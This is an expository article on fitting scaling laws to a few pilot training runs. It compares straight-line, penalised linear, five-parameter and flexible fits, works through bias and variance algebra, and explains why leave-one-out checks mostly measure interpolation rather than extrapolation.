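# Fitting capability scaling laws to a few training runs: penalised linear fits, leave-one-out checks and flexible fits compared

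## Predicting a large training run from a few small ones

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Developers use scaling laws to forecast the results of an expensive training run before paying for it. They carry out several smaller, cheaper training runs, called pilot runs, then fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned size. The pilot runs normally share a recipe with the large run, which covers the architecture, data, optimiser and everything else about training apart from scale.

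Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a typical example in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for four durations each. They used those 16 runs to forecast the results of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The graded set of small runs, called a ladder, took less than 1% of the computation that the two larger models needed.

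Most of the effort in a project like this goes into designing and training the pilot runs. The curve-fitting gets less attention, and Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, observe that the field has largely treated it as routine. But the analyst has to choose what kind of curve to fit. With only a handful of data points, the cautious option from classical statistics is a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients, which the analyst checks by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others. The alternative is a flexible curve that can follow bends in the data. No published study appears to have made this exact comparison on a set of training runs, so the case for either method has to rest on studies that address parts of the question.

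### Loss and the power law

The usual notation comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments the model trains on. C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each token takes about 2N operations on the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and about 4N on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, so C ≈ 6ND.

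The loss, L, measures prediction error on text, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of N, D or C over more than six orders of magnitude, when the other resources are not the bottleneck. The exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95.

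Such a decline can't go on for ever, since some of the next token is unpredictable even in principle. Write E for the loss floor, the loss that no amount of scale would remove, and X for whichever resource varies. Then

$$L = E + \frac{A}{X^{a}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \log(L - E) = \log A - a \log X.$$

The right-hand form is a straight line with slope −a, so every tenfold increase in X multiplies the excess loss, L − E, by the same factor, 10 to the power −a (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*). If the analyst plots L without subtracting the floor, E, the points flatten out instead of following the line. A linear fit therefore needs a value for the floor, which can't be observed directly and must be estimated as part of the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that an error in the floor can distort the exponent.

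### Five parameters and a short ladder

The most popular formula treats model size and data separately. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

E is the loss of an ideal predictor of the text. The second term is how much a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of that ideal. The third is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The formula has five constants to fit, and an appendix to *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists their 2022 values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

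An example with these values shows how much the prediction depends on the assumed floor. Suppose the formula is exactly true, and an analyst has two pilot runs at 20 tokens per parameter, one with 100 million parameters and a loss of 3.49, the other with a billion parameters and a loss of 2.58. The analyst wants to predict the loss of a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 4,900 times the compute of the larger pilot run. The formula gives 1.94. A straight line in log excess loss against log compute passes exactly through both pilot runs whatever floor the analyst assumes, but it predicts 1.93 with the correct floor, 1.85 with a floor of 1.50, and 2.04 with a floor of 1.90. If the analyst ignores the floor and fits log L instead, the line still passes exactly through both runs but predicts 1.48, which is lower than any model could reach.

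Fitting all five constants is harder than fitting a line, because the floor and the exponents enter the formula non-linearly. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to over 400 models. They compared predicted and observed log losses with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors but linear for large ones, so a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. They ran a numerical search from a grid of starting points and kept the best result.

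Few ladders are that long. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that those reporting the number of data points used anywhere from 4 to several hundred, mostly fewer than 50. With one final loss per model, a ladder of four models cannot determine five constants. Five models generally can, but the curve then passes through every point, leaving nothing from which to estimate the noise. Eight models leave three spare observations. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, call five models "a safe bet", after estimating more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models. But they also fitted the losses at intermediate checkpoints within each run, so their five models supplied far more than five data points, although points from one run are hardly independent of each other.

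The spacing of the runs matters as well as their number. If every pilot run uses 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise together, and the formula has to separate two terms that follow nearly the same curve. With the exponents above, a tenfold increase in scale cuts one term to 46% of its former value and the other to 52%. Statisticians call this collinearity, and it makes the separate effects of N and D hard to estimate. When a sum of power laws is fitted over a narrow pilot range, small noise in the measured losses therefore turns into large errors outside that range (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*). Varying the ratio of tokens to parameters helps, but *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out that the five-parameter law needs good runs across a broad set of (N, D) pairs, while a curve in C alone needs only the best loss at each compute level.

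Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much the resulting fits can vary. For four published ladders, they searched for sets of constants that matched the runs at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75.

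Choshen and colleagues compared the five fitted constants across model families and found that three combinations of them explained 99.49% of the variance, with A closely correlated with a, and B with b. This is some evidence that a form with fewer constants could work, although some of the correlation probably comes from the fitting itself, since a larger A and a larger a can offset each other over a narrow range.

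### Beyond the pilot range, and beyond loss

Developers need to extrapolate beyond their largest pilot run, rather than interpolate between pilot runs. The Delphi suite, an open series of training runs of increasing size from the Marin project, allows a comparison of the two. *Meta Models* (2026) fits a five-parameter law to 81 Delphi runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, then uses TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for small tables, to predict the law's residuals. Holding out one compute budget at a time from the 81 runs gave an average error of 0.0044 nats. The error on the run at 10²³ FLOPs, 333 times the largest budget in the fit, was 0.032 nats, about seven times as large.

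Some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because any error in the slope has a larger effect the further the line extends. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can span and stay accurate. Long extrapolations sometimes succeed, though. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation page for one of the Delphi models, reports that a preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of that same 10²³ FLOP run.

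Also, most people want to know a model's capability rather than its loss. Capability can be measured by the model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) or by the length of task it can complete, in human working time. Scores do not necessarily follow a power law. On the Delphi models, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, even while the probabilities the models give to the right answers improve smoothly. Bhagia and colleagues therefore predict loss on the task from scale, then accuracy from that loss, and each step adds error.

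### The fits in order of flexibility

The candidate fits run from rigid to flexible roughly as follows.

| Fit | Form | Constants to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Line in log compute | log L, or log(L − E) with a given floor, against log C | 2 |
| Penalised linear fit | A weighted sum of chosen predictors, such as log N and log D | One per predictor and an intercept, under a penalty |
| Five-parameter law | E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ | 5 |
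| Broken power law with n breaks | n + 1 power-law segments with smooth joins | 3n + 3 |
| Kernel method, tree ensemble or neural network | No fixed formula | Often more than there are runs |

Straight-line fits on logarithms are very common in the papers Li and colleagues surveyed. The team generally advises against such fits because taking logarithms changes the distribution of the errors and gives extra weight to errors at small values.

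Ridge regression chooses the coefficients of a linear fit by minimising the sum of the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, which is a constant times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, or towards another target if the analyst picks one, and makes the estimates more stable when predictors are collinear. The lasso penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares. It can set some coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those predictors from the fit.

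The penalised fit's place in the table is approximate. A linear fit with twenty predictors and a weak penalty is more flexible than the five-parameter law. The five-parameter law also becomes linear in E, A and B once the analyst fixes the two exponents, so the analyst can penalise that fit too.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) joins several power laws end to end, so that the slope on logarithmic axes can change at each break. Even with one break, the formula has six constants. With enough segments it can fit any smooth curve in one variable, but that flexibility alone is not evidence that it extrapolates well. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) explains why the extra freedom is useful. Many real curves start flat and only later begin to fall, and the simplest power laws can't fit this shape because they have no inflection point.

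The methods in the last row do not assume a formula. A kernel method predicts a new run from the pilot runs most similar to it, a tree ensemble adds up many small step functions, and a neural network composes many simple non-linear functions. The usual tree ensemble predicts a constant beyond the largest pilot run, which is a serious handicap when the aim is to predict larger runs.

The analyst still has to choose among these fits and set the strength of any penalty. Leave-one-out checking removes one run, fits the rest, measures the error in predicting the removed run, and repeats this for every run. The analyst keeps the fit with the smallest average error, called the leave-one-out error, although most of the predictions being averaged are interpolations.

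### Three questions and a standard

"Is a penalised linear fit with leave-one-out checks more reliable than a flexible fit?" bundles together three questions, and the answers could differ.

1. Does a simpler form extrapolate better?
2. Does a penalty add anything to a form that is already simple?
3. Does leave-one-out error pick the fit that will do best on larger runs?

On the first question, Bhagia and colleagues found that replacing N and D with compute alone made the curve fit the pilot runs worse on all eight of their tasks. Yet the average error in forecasting task loss fell, from 5.2% to about 4.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.6% to about 5.9% for the larger one. The compute-only forecast was clearly worse on the MMLU benchmark, however, and two target models from one recipe are weak evidence. Neither fit had a penalty, so these results don't help answer the second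 question. On the third, Choshen and colleagues mention that cross-validation, the family of checks that includes leave-one-out, failed to detect a pilot run with unusual results that was making the forecast worse.

"More reliable" will mean two things. The first is a smaller error on runs larger than any in the fit. A forward hold-out tests this by fitting the smaller runs and predicting the largest. How small the error should be depends on the decision. Choshen and colleagues put the best typical error at about 4% of the loss, close to the variation they found between repeated runs of one architecture, and argue that errors of up to 20% can still separate many design choices. But a percentage of total loss makes a forecast look more accurate than it is, because most of a large model's loss is a floor that scaling can't reduce. In the worked case above, an error of 1% in the final loss is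 8% of the excess loss above that floor, and making up the difference would take about two-thirds more compute.

The second is calibrated error bars, meaning that about 90% of outcomes should fall inside a method's 90% intervals. Li and colleagues found that most of the papers in their survey did not report validating their laws in any meaningful way, so there is much less evidence on this than on average error. The usual intervals are also calculated as if the formula were correct. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren draw a 90% band around an extrapolated line. The band widens with distance, as it should, but it is valid only if both the floor and the power law are correct. If an analyst drew such a band around the line with the floor at 1.50, the pilot runs could be very precise and the band narrow, yet the forecast could be wrong by far more than the band's width.

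## What a penalty does to an extrapolated line

A penalty makes the coefficients of a fit less sensitive to noise but pulls them away from the values that fit the data best. In statistical terms, it reduces variance and increases bias. The effect on the extrapolated line depends heavily on which coefficient the analyst penalises.

Suppose the pilot runs use 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs, and the analyst wants to forecast a run at 10²⁴, 100 times the largest. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a run's compute in FLOPs, minus 20, so that the pilot runs are at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and the target is at 4. Let y be the base-10 logarithm of the excess loss, and assume for now that the analyst knows the loss floor. The true relationship is a straight line, y = m + bx, and each run's measured y includes independent noise with standard deviation s.

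Least squares estimates m as the average of the five y values. It estimates b as Σxy/10, because the squares of the five x values add up to 10. The two estimates have variances s²/5 and s²/10, and their errors are uncorrelated. The forecast is the estimate of m plus four times the estimate of b, so its variance is

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{5} + \frac{4^2}{10}\right) = 1.8\,s^2,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 1.34s.

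A quadratic adds a third term, c(x² − 2). Subtracting 2 makes the term average zero over the five pilot runs, so the estimates of m and b don't change. Its values at those runs are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, whose squares sum to 14, so the estimate of c has variance s²/14. At the target, x² − 2 is also 14. The new term therefore adds 14² × s²/14 = 14s² to the variance of the forecast, for a total of 15.8s² and a standard deviation of 3.97s. That is about three times the line's standard deviation, and the difference grows further from the pilot runs. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, the standard deviations are 1.95s for the line and 9.3s for the quadratic.

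### Ridge on the slope

In the notation of Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularizaton*, ridge minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top \beta)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2,$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Analysts normally leave the intercept out of the penalty. With a single slope, the solution is Σxy/(10 + λ), which is the least-squares slope multiplied by 10/(10 + λ). The mean squared error of the forecast is its variance plus the square of its bias:

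$$\frac{s^2}{5} + 16\left[\frac{10\,s^2}{(10+\lambda)^2} + \frac{\lambda^2 b^2}{(10+\lambda)^2}\right].$$

With b = −0.1, ten times the compute cuts the excess loss by 21%, and s = 0.01 means noise of about 2.3% in that loss. A penalty of 1 lowers the forecast's standard deviation from 0.0134 to 0.0123. But it also flattens the average fitted slope from −0.1 to −0.0909, which makes the forecast 0.036 too high at four decades of compute above the middle run. The total (root-mean-square) error rises from 0.013 to 0.038.

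Ridge improves the forecast only if the bracket is smaller than s²/10, its value without a penalty. Multiplying out and cancelling gives

$$\lambda < \frac{2s^2}{b^2 - s^2/10}.$$

(If b² is less than s²/10, any penalty helps.) The limit doesn't depend on the distance to the target, so a penalty that worsens the forecast at 10²⁴ also worsens it at 10²³ and 10²⁶. With the numbers above, the limit is 0.02. The best penalty, s²/b² = 0.01, lowers the total error by less than 0.05%.

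So ridge can barely help here, because the slope is already well determined. Even with five runs, it is about 32 times its standard error. Ridge is known for helping with a different kind of problem. Hastie demonstrates it on a simulation with 100 observations and 54 predictors, where the least-squares coefficients are unbiased but highly variable. A penalty of 1 would help with the five runs only if the noise exceeded 0.069, or about 17% of the excess loss in each run.

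The lasso does slightly worse. Its penalty is λ|b|, and minimising this together with the squared errors moves the slope towards zero by λ/20, whatever the slope's size. As long as the slope is clearly different from zero, this adds bias to the forecast without reducing its variance, because shifting an estimate by a constant leaves its variance unchanged. The lasso's advantage is that it can discard useless predictors, which doesn't help when the ladder has only one predictor.

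### What the penalty assumes about the slope

Ridge has a Bayesian interpretation, which Hastie explains. *Bayes beats Cross Validation* (Tew, Boley and Schmidt, 2023) builds on it to choose the penalty. If the analyst's beliefs about the slope before seeing any runs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², then the mean of the updated beliefs after seeing the runs is exactly the ridge estimate with λ = s²/τ². The lasso corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal.

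This lets the analyst judge whether λ is reasonable. A penalty of 1 with s = 0.01 gives τ = 0.01, which amounts to being about 95% sure, before seeing the data, that ten times the compute changes the excess loss by less than 5% in either direction. That is implausible given how scaling curves usually look, and the true slope in the example lies ten standard deviations from the centre of this prior.

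Zero is also a strange centre for the prior, since a slope of zero means that more compute brings no improvement. As the penalty grows, the forecast for 10²⁴ FLOPs approaches the average of the pilot runs. At that average, the predicted excess loss would be 58% higher than that of the largest pilot run, even though the planned model uses 100 times the compute.

The penalty doesn't have to pull towards zero. van Wieringen and Binder (2020), in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, replace the penalty on β with one on β − β₀, where β₀ is a shrinkage target taken from earlier data. In Bayesian terms, the target is the mean of the prior. For the five runs, with a target slope b₀, the estimate becomes

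$$\frac{\sum xy + \lambda b_0}{10 + \lambda},$$

a weighted average of the least-squares slope, with weight 10, and the target, with weight λ. All the earlier algebra carries over once b − b₀ replaces b. If the target lies within one standard error of the true slope, every penalty helps, however strong. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) makes the same point for non-linear models: the target need not be correct to reduce the error, but closer targets give less bias and larger gains.

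The gains for the five runs are still modest. With a target of −0.09 and a true slope of −0.1, the best penalty is 1, which reduces the total error by 4%. If the noise were three times as large, the best penalty would be 9 and would bring a worthwhile reduction in total error, from 0.040 to 0.031. A good target matters most when the ladder is noisy or short.

A published exponent is an obvious choice of target, provided it comes from the same formula as the fit. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.076 for model size, while Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.34. The two differ partly because the earlier formula has no loss floor, so 0.076 would be the wrong target for a fit to log excess loss.

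It is less clear how tight the prior should be. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that changes in architecture or data alter the coefficients of a scaling law but not its exponents. It gives an exponent of one-third for model size (at the best ratio of width to depth) and one-third for data. If N and D grow in proportion, that implies a slope of −1/6 per decade of compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents imply a slope between −0.14 and −0.17. A tight prior makes sense if the hypothesis is right, but it may not be. In the five-run example, a target that is off by 0.03 is about nine standard errors away and should get almost no weight.

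Results from machine learning on tabular data suggest that exponents transfer better between methods than between datasets. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) fits 71 learning curves from nine methods on eight datasets. Using one exponent for all methods on a dataset lowered the average R², the share of variance explained, by less than 0.01 on seven of the eight datasets. The exponents ranged from 0.0055 on a delivery-time dataset to 0.18 on a weather dataset. But R² was calculated on the same data used for the fit, and each curve kept its own amplitude and floor, which could compensate for considerable error in the exponent.

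*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) uses one set of constants for all optimisers and lets them differ only in how they rescale N and D, because fitting a separate five-parameter law to each optimiser gave unreliable constants. This amounts to an infinitely strong penalty on differences between optimisers in the shared constants, with the common values estimated from the data.

The target can also come from the pilot runs. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, fitted a seven-parameter law for models that receive extra training on long documents. The law has a constant and one power-law term each for model size, ordinary training tokens and long-context tokens. Even with 100 training configurations, quite different sets of parameter values could fit about equally well. Because the configurations formed a grid, the team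 could hold two variables fixed and fit a power law in the third. They took the median exponent from many such slices. In the joint fit, they penalised only exponents above the median, by the square of the excess.

Qiao and colleagues' fit predicted held-out models more than three times as large as any in the fit, with an average error below 2% in the logarithm of their perplexity measure. That is a good result for a penalised fit with many constants. It isn't clear how much the penalty contributed, because the comparisons they describe are between formulas, not between penalised and unpenalised versions of one formula. The fitted constant that acts as a loss floor came out negative, which is impossible for a real limit, but forcing it to be zero or above made the forecasts substantially worse. Qiao and colleagues treat the law as valid only over a finite range.

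### A penalty on curvature alone

The analyst can instead leave the slope free and penalise only the bend. In the five-run quadratic, a penalty κ on c² multiplies the estimate of c by 14/(14 + κ). The contribution of c to the variance of the forecast becomes

$$14^2 \times \frac{14\,s^2}{(14+\kappa)^2}.$$

A penalty of 14 halves the estimate of c and reduces its contribution to the variance from 14s² to 3.5s². The total variance is then 5.3s², and the standard deviation is 2.30s, which is between those of the line and the quadratic.

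If the true curve bends, the line and the penalised fit are also biased. The line leaves out the bend and misses by 14c at the target. The penalised fit recovers half of the bend on average and misses by 7c, while the quadratic has no bias. The mean squared errors are therefore 1.8s² + 196c² for the line, 5.3s² + 49c² for the penalised fit and 15.8s² for the quadratic. The penalised fit beats the line when c is larger than about 0.15s in size, and it beats the quadratic when c is smaller than about 0.46s in size.

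| True c | Line | Curvature penalty of 14 | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34s | 2.30s | 3.97s |
| 0.1s | 1.94s | 2.41s | 3.97s |
| 0.27s | 3.97s | 2.97s | 3.97s |
| 0.5s | 7.13s | 4.19s | 3.97s |
| 1.0s | 14.1s | 7.37s | 3.97s |

The entries are total errors. The range from 0.15s to 0.46s covers the cases that are hardest to judge from the data. It corresponds to a bend of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 standard errors, which is too weak to show up reliably in five runs but strong enough to spoil a forecast two decades out. The penalised fit is also a reasonable hedge, because it is never the worst of the three.

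Ignoring the loss floor can produce such a bend. Suppose the floor is 1.69 nats, the middle run has an excess loss of 1 nat, and the excess loss follows the line with slope −0.1, but the analyst fits log L without subtracting the floor. The fitted c for the five values of log L is then 0.0027. If the noise in log L is 0.01, the total errors at 10²⁴ FLOPs are 0.037 for the line, 0.040 for the quadratic and 0.028 for the penalised fit. If the noise is only 0.002, they are 0.034, 0.009 and 0.016, so with more precise runs the quadratic, the most flexible fit, is the most accurate by a wide margin.

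This example also provides the strongest argument for ordinary ridge. Because log L flattens as compute grows, the line through the pilot runs is too steep for the target, and a penalty on the slope makes it flatter. A penalty of 3 removes nearly all the bias at 10²⁴ and, with noise of 0.01, reduces the total error to 0.011, far below that of the other three fits. But the penalty is a crude substitute for the missing floor, and the right strength depends on how far the forecast extrapolates. For a forecast at 10²⁶, it would be about 5.

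If the curve steepens beyond the pilot range, the best penalty is negative, which makes the line steeper than the unpenalised fit. Assuming too high a floor makes the curve steepen in this way. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves a general version of this result for large datasets. When there are fewer predictors than observations and only the inputs move to a new range, the best ridge penalty is positive, but it can be negative if the relationship between inputs and output also changes. An analyst cannot tell from the pilot runs which way the curve will bend beyond them.

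Curvature penalties also work on curves far more flexible than a quadratic. A penalised spline joins many short polynomial pieces and is fitted with a penalty on differences between neighbouring coefficients. According to *Robust penalized spline estimation with difference penalties* (2020), a penalty on second differences pulls the curve towards a straight line, while a penalty on first differences would pull it towards a constant. A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law, so a strong enough second-order penalty turns a flexible fit on those axes into a power law.

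The order of the penalty can visibly change the fit. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) fits curves that rise over time and then level off. Its first-order penalty did not penalise a logarithmic rise but did penalise levelling off, so the fitted curve reached its plateau 1.8 seconds late. The second-order penalty did not penalise any power-law rate.

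### When model size and data rise together

So far compute has been the only predictor. Suppose the analyst uses log N and log D instead, and every pilot run has 20 tokens per parameter. Then log D is log N plus a constant, so the two predictors are identical once the analyst subtracts their averages. The fitted values depend only on the sum of the two coefficients, B = β_N + β_D, and the runs contain no information about how to split B between them.

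Ridge divides it anyway. Its penalty can be rewritten as

$$\lambda(\beta_N^2 + \beta_D^2) = \frac{\lambda}{2}B^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(\beta_N - \beta_D)^2.$$

The squared errors depend only on the sum β_N + β_D, and for a given sum the ridge penalty is smallest when the two coefficients are equal. The fit therefore gives each predictor half the combined slope, whatever their true effects. This agrees with Hastie's result that identical predictors get identical ridge coefficients. The sum shrinks as much as the coefficient in a one-predictor fit with half the penalty.

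Suppose the true coefficients are −0.15 for log N and −0.05 for log D. Ridge estimates about −0.10 for each. For a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, both pairs predict a change of −0.20 in the log excess loss, so the even split causes no error when the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. But if the developer keeps the model size and trains on ten times as much data, at 200 tokens per parameter, the excess loss falls by 11%, while ridge predicts 21%. If the developer instead trains a model ten times as large on the same data, the excess loss falls by 29%, and ridge again predicts 21%.

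The even split depends on the choice of predictors. If the analyst fits the same runs using log N and log C, scaled to equal variance as is common before ridge, each predictor gets half the slope. C's half then splits equally between N and D, because C is proportional to their product. This gives N three-quarters of the slope and D one-quarter, which happens to be correct in this example.

A shrinkage target has its greatest influence here. With targets for both coefficients, the fitted difference β_N − β_D equals the difference between the targets, even if the penalty is tiny. The pilot runs determine the coefficients' combined slope, but the split between them comes entirely from the targets. Using a published pair of exponents as targets can be sensible, but the analyst should then attribute the split to the earlier study.

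The lasso doesn't determine how B is divided between N and D. Its penalty, λ(|β_N| + |β_D|), is the same for every division in which both coefficients have the same sign, so all of these solutions tie. Which one the software returns may depend on its order of calculation, or on rounding if the predictors differ very slightly, perhaps because D is a whole number of training steps. The fit can give the entire slope to N, implying that extra data has no effect, or do the reverse. The elastic net, which mixes the lasso and ridge penalties, breaks the tie in favour of an even split.

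The five-parameter law has a milder form of the same problem, because its two power-law terms are only nearly collinear. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, measure this with the condition number, which indicates how much small errors in the data can change the fitted coefficients. They prove that when all runs share one tokens-per-parameter ratio, the condition number for A and B grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents of N and D. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, it was between 1,000 and 10,000 on the 14 model sizes they used.

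Some real ladders use the same ratio of tokens to parameters for every model. The Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, all used 20 tokens per parameter, and the DataDecide suite used 100. Kricheli and colleagues checked whether 24 published designs had a condition number of at most 100. Thirteen failed, including the ladder of Bhagia and colleagues, which used four ratios. Most of the 13 exceeded the limit by less than a factor of four, which Kricheli and colleagues interpret as a weakly determined split rather than an unusable fit.

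Ridge always improves the condition number, because it adds λ to every eigenvalue of the matrix that the fit has to invert. The coefficients then look stable from one sample to the next, but that is no evidence that the split between N and D is right. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) offers another numerical fix, which searches only over the two exponents and solves for E, A and B by linear regression at each step. This makes the best fit easier to find but also adds no information about N and D.

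For a ladder whose runs all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, Kricheli and colleagues recommend merging the two terms into one. The resulting formula, E + ψ/Nᵃ, has three constants and doesn't cover other ratios. For forecasts at other ratios, their example of an adequate design splits 20 runs evenly between two ratios, 20 and 400 tokens per parameter.

### Why tree ensembles go flat

A decision tree divides the range of compute into intervals and predicts the average result of the training runs in each one. The top interval includes the largest pilot run and all compute beyond it, so the tree gives the same prediction at 10²⁴ FLOPs as at 10²². For this reason, *scikit-learn's Decision Trees*, a documentation page for a software library, lists poor extrapolation among the method's disadvantages.

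A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu, 2019) shows that the forest's prediction is a weighted average of the training values, with non-negative weights that add up to one, so it can't fall outside their range. Gradient boosting grows each tree to correct the errors of the trees before it, then adds up their predictions (*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, 2019). The weighted-average argument doesn't cover a sum, but each tree is constant beyond its last threshold, so the sum is too.

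For the five runs, a tree that isolates the largest run predicts an excess loss 58% too high at 10²⁴, even without noise. Ridge on the slope is that far off only when the penalty reaches 10. A forest has a larger error than the single tree if each of its trees is trained on five draws with replacement. About a third of those samples leave out the largest run, and the forest's average prediction of the log excess loss corresponds to an excess loss about 74% too high.

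Larger datasets don't remove the problem. *Progression* (2024) trained four methods on 1,000 simulated points and tested them far outside the training range, and the random forest did worst under every shift. A variant that fits local lines inside the forest did much better. Zhang and colleagues found that a forest's error in forecasting Iowa's 2015 corn yields was just over 10% higher than linear regression's. Yields had been rising for years, and a forest cannot predict a yield higher than any in its training data.

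Their remedy is to fit a lasso first and grow the forest on its residuals. Beyond the training range, the forest then adds only a constant correction, so the trend comes from the line. In their simulated extrapolations, the hybrid was far more accurate than a forest alone, but when the true relationship was linear, the lasso alone did about as well. The *Meta Models* fit to the Delphi runs takes a similar approach, with a neural network in place of the forest, but it used 81 runs. In a five-run ladder, a line uses two of the five degrees of freedom, and the residuals are mostly noise.

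## What leave-one-out error measures and what it misses

In the five-run example, the best form and the best penalty depended on the noise and on how much the true curve bends, neither of which an analyst knows in advance. Leave-one-out checking picks the form or penalty with the smallest average squared error on the left-out runs.

For a linear fit, this takes no refitting. Let ŷᵢ be the fitted value at run i with all the runs included, and ŷ₋ᵢ the prediction for that run from the others. A point that already lies on a least-squares curve doesn't move the curve, so leaving out run i has the same effect as changing its measured value from yᵢ to ŷ₋ᵢ. A run's leverage, hᵢ, is how far the fitted value at that run moves when its measured value moves by one unit. So ŷᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ = hᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ), which rearranges to

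$$y_i - \hat y_{-i} = \frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

The leave-one-out residual is the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage. Tew and colleagues give the same formula for ridge, where the leverage also depends on the penalty. The formula isn't exact for the five-parameter law, which is non-linear, so the analyst has to refit the constants once for each run left out.

For a line fitted to the five runs, the leverage is 1/5 + x²/10, which gives 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 from the smallest run to the largest. These add up to 2, the number of constants in the fit. Leaving out the largest run makes its residual 2.5 times as large. For the quadratic, the leverages are 0.89, 0.37, 0.49, 0.37 and 0.89, and leaving out the smallest or largest run makes its residual 8.75 times as large.

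If a run has a leverage of 1, the curve passes through it whatever its value, and the leave-one-out formula gives zero divided by zero. *First-Principles Identification of Higher-Order Configurational Energy Terms* (2026), a materials-science paper, gives no leave-one-out score for a model with as many constants as observations, because omitting any observation leaves the model undetermined. Leave-one-out also can't score a five-parameter law fitted to the final losses of five runs. With six runs, every refit passes exactly through the remaining five.

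### Mostly a test of interpolation

If the true relationship is a straight line, the residual at run i has variance s²(1 − hᵢ), so the expected squared leave-one-out residual is s²/(1 − hᵢ). Averaged over the five runs, that is 1.82s² for the line and 4.53s² for the quadratic. For a new run at 10²⁴ FLOPs, the expected squared error, including the noise in that run, is 2.8s² for the line and 16.8s² for the quadratic. Leave-one-out therefore ranks the two forms correctly here, but greatly understates the quadratic's forecast error.

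Ranking fits by leave-one-out error can go wrong if the true curve is quadratic, because a bend of size c adds 12.1c² to the line's expected leave-one-out error but 196c² to its expected squared forecast error.

| True c | Leave-one-out, line | Leave-one-out, quadratic | Forecast at 10²⁴, line | Forecast at 10²⁴, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8s² | 4.5s² | 2.8s² | 16.8s² |
| 0.2s | 2.3s² | 4.5s² | 10.6s² | 16.8s² |
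| 0.4s | 3.8s² | 4.5s² | 34.2s² | 16.8s² |
| 0.6s | 6.2s² | 4.5s² | 73.4s² | 16.8s² |

On average, the line has the lower leave-one-out error until c reaches 0.47s, but it forecasts better only up to 0.27s. Between those values, an analyst who chooses by leave-one-out error will tend to pick the worse forecaster.

Three of the five left-out runs lie inside the range of the others, so predicting them is interpolation. The other two, the smallest and largest runs, are each one decade outside the range of the rest, while the target is two decades beyond the largest run. Leave-one-out error therefore understates the effects of both extra noise and a missed bend, but it understates the effect of the bend more. Switching from the line to the quadratic adds about five times as much noise variance to the forecast error as to the leave-one-out error. For a missed bend, the ratio is about 16. Adding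 runs in the same range makes the leave-one-out error less noisy, but an even larger share of it then comes from interpolation.

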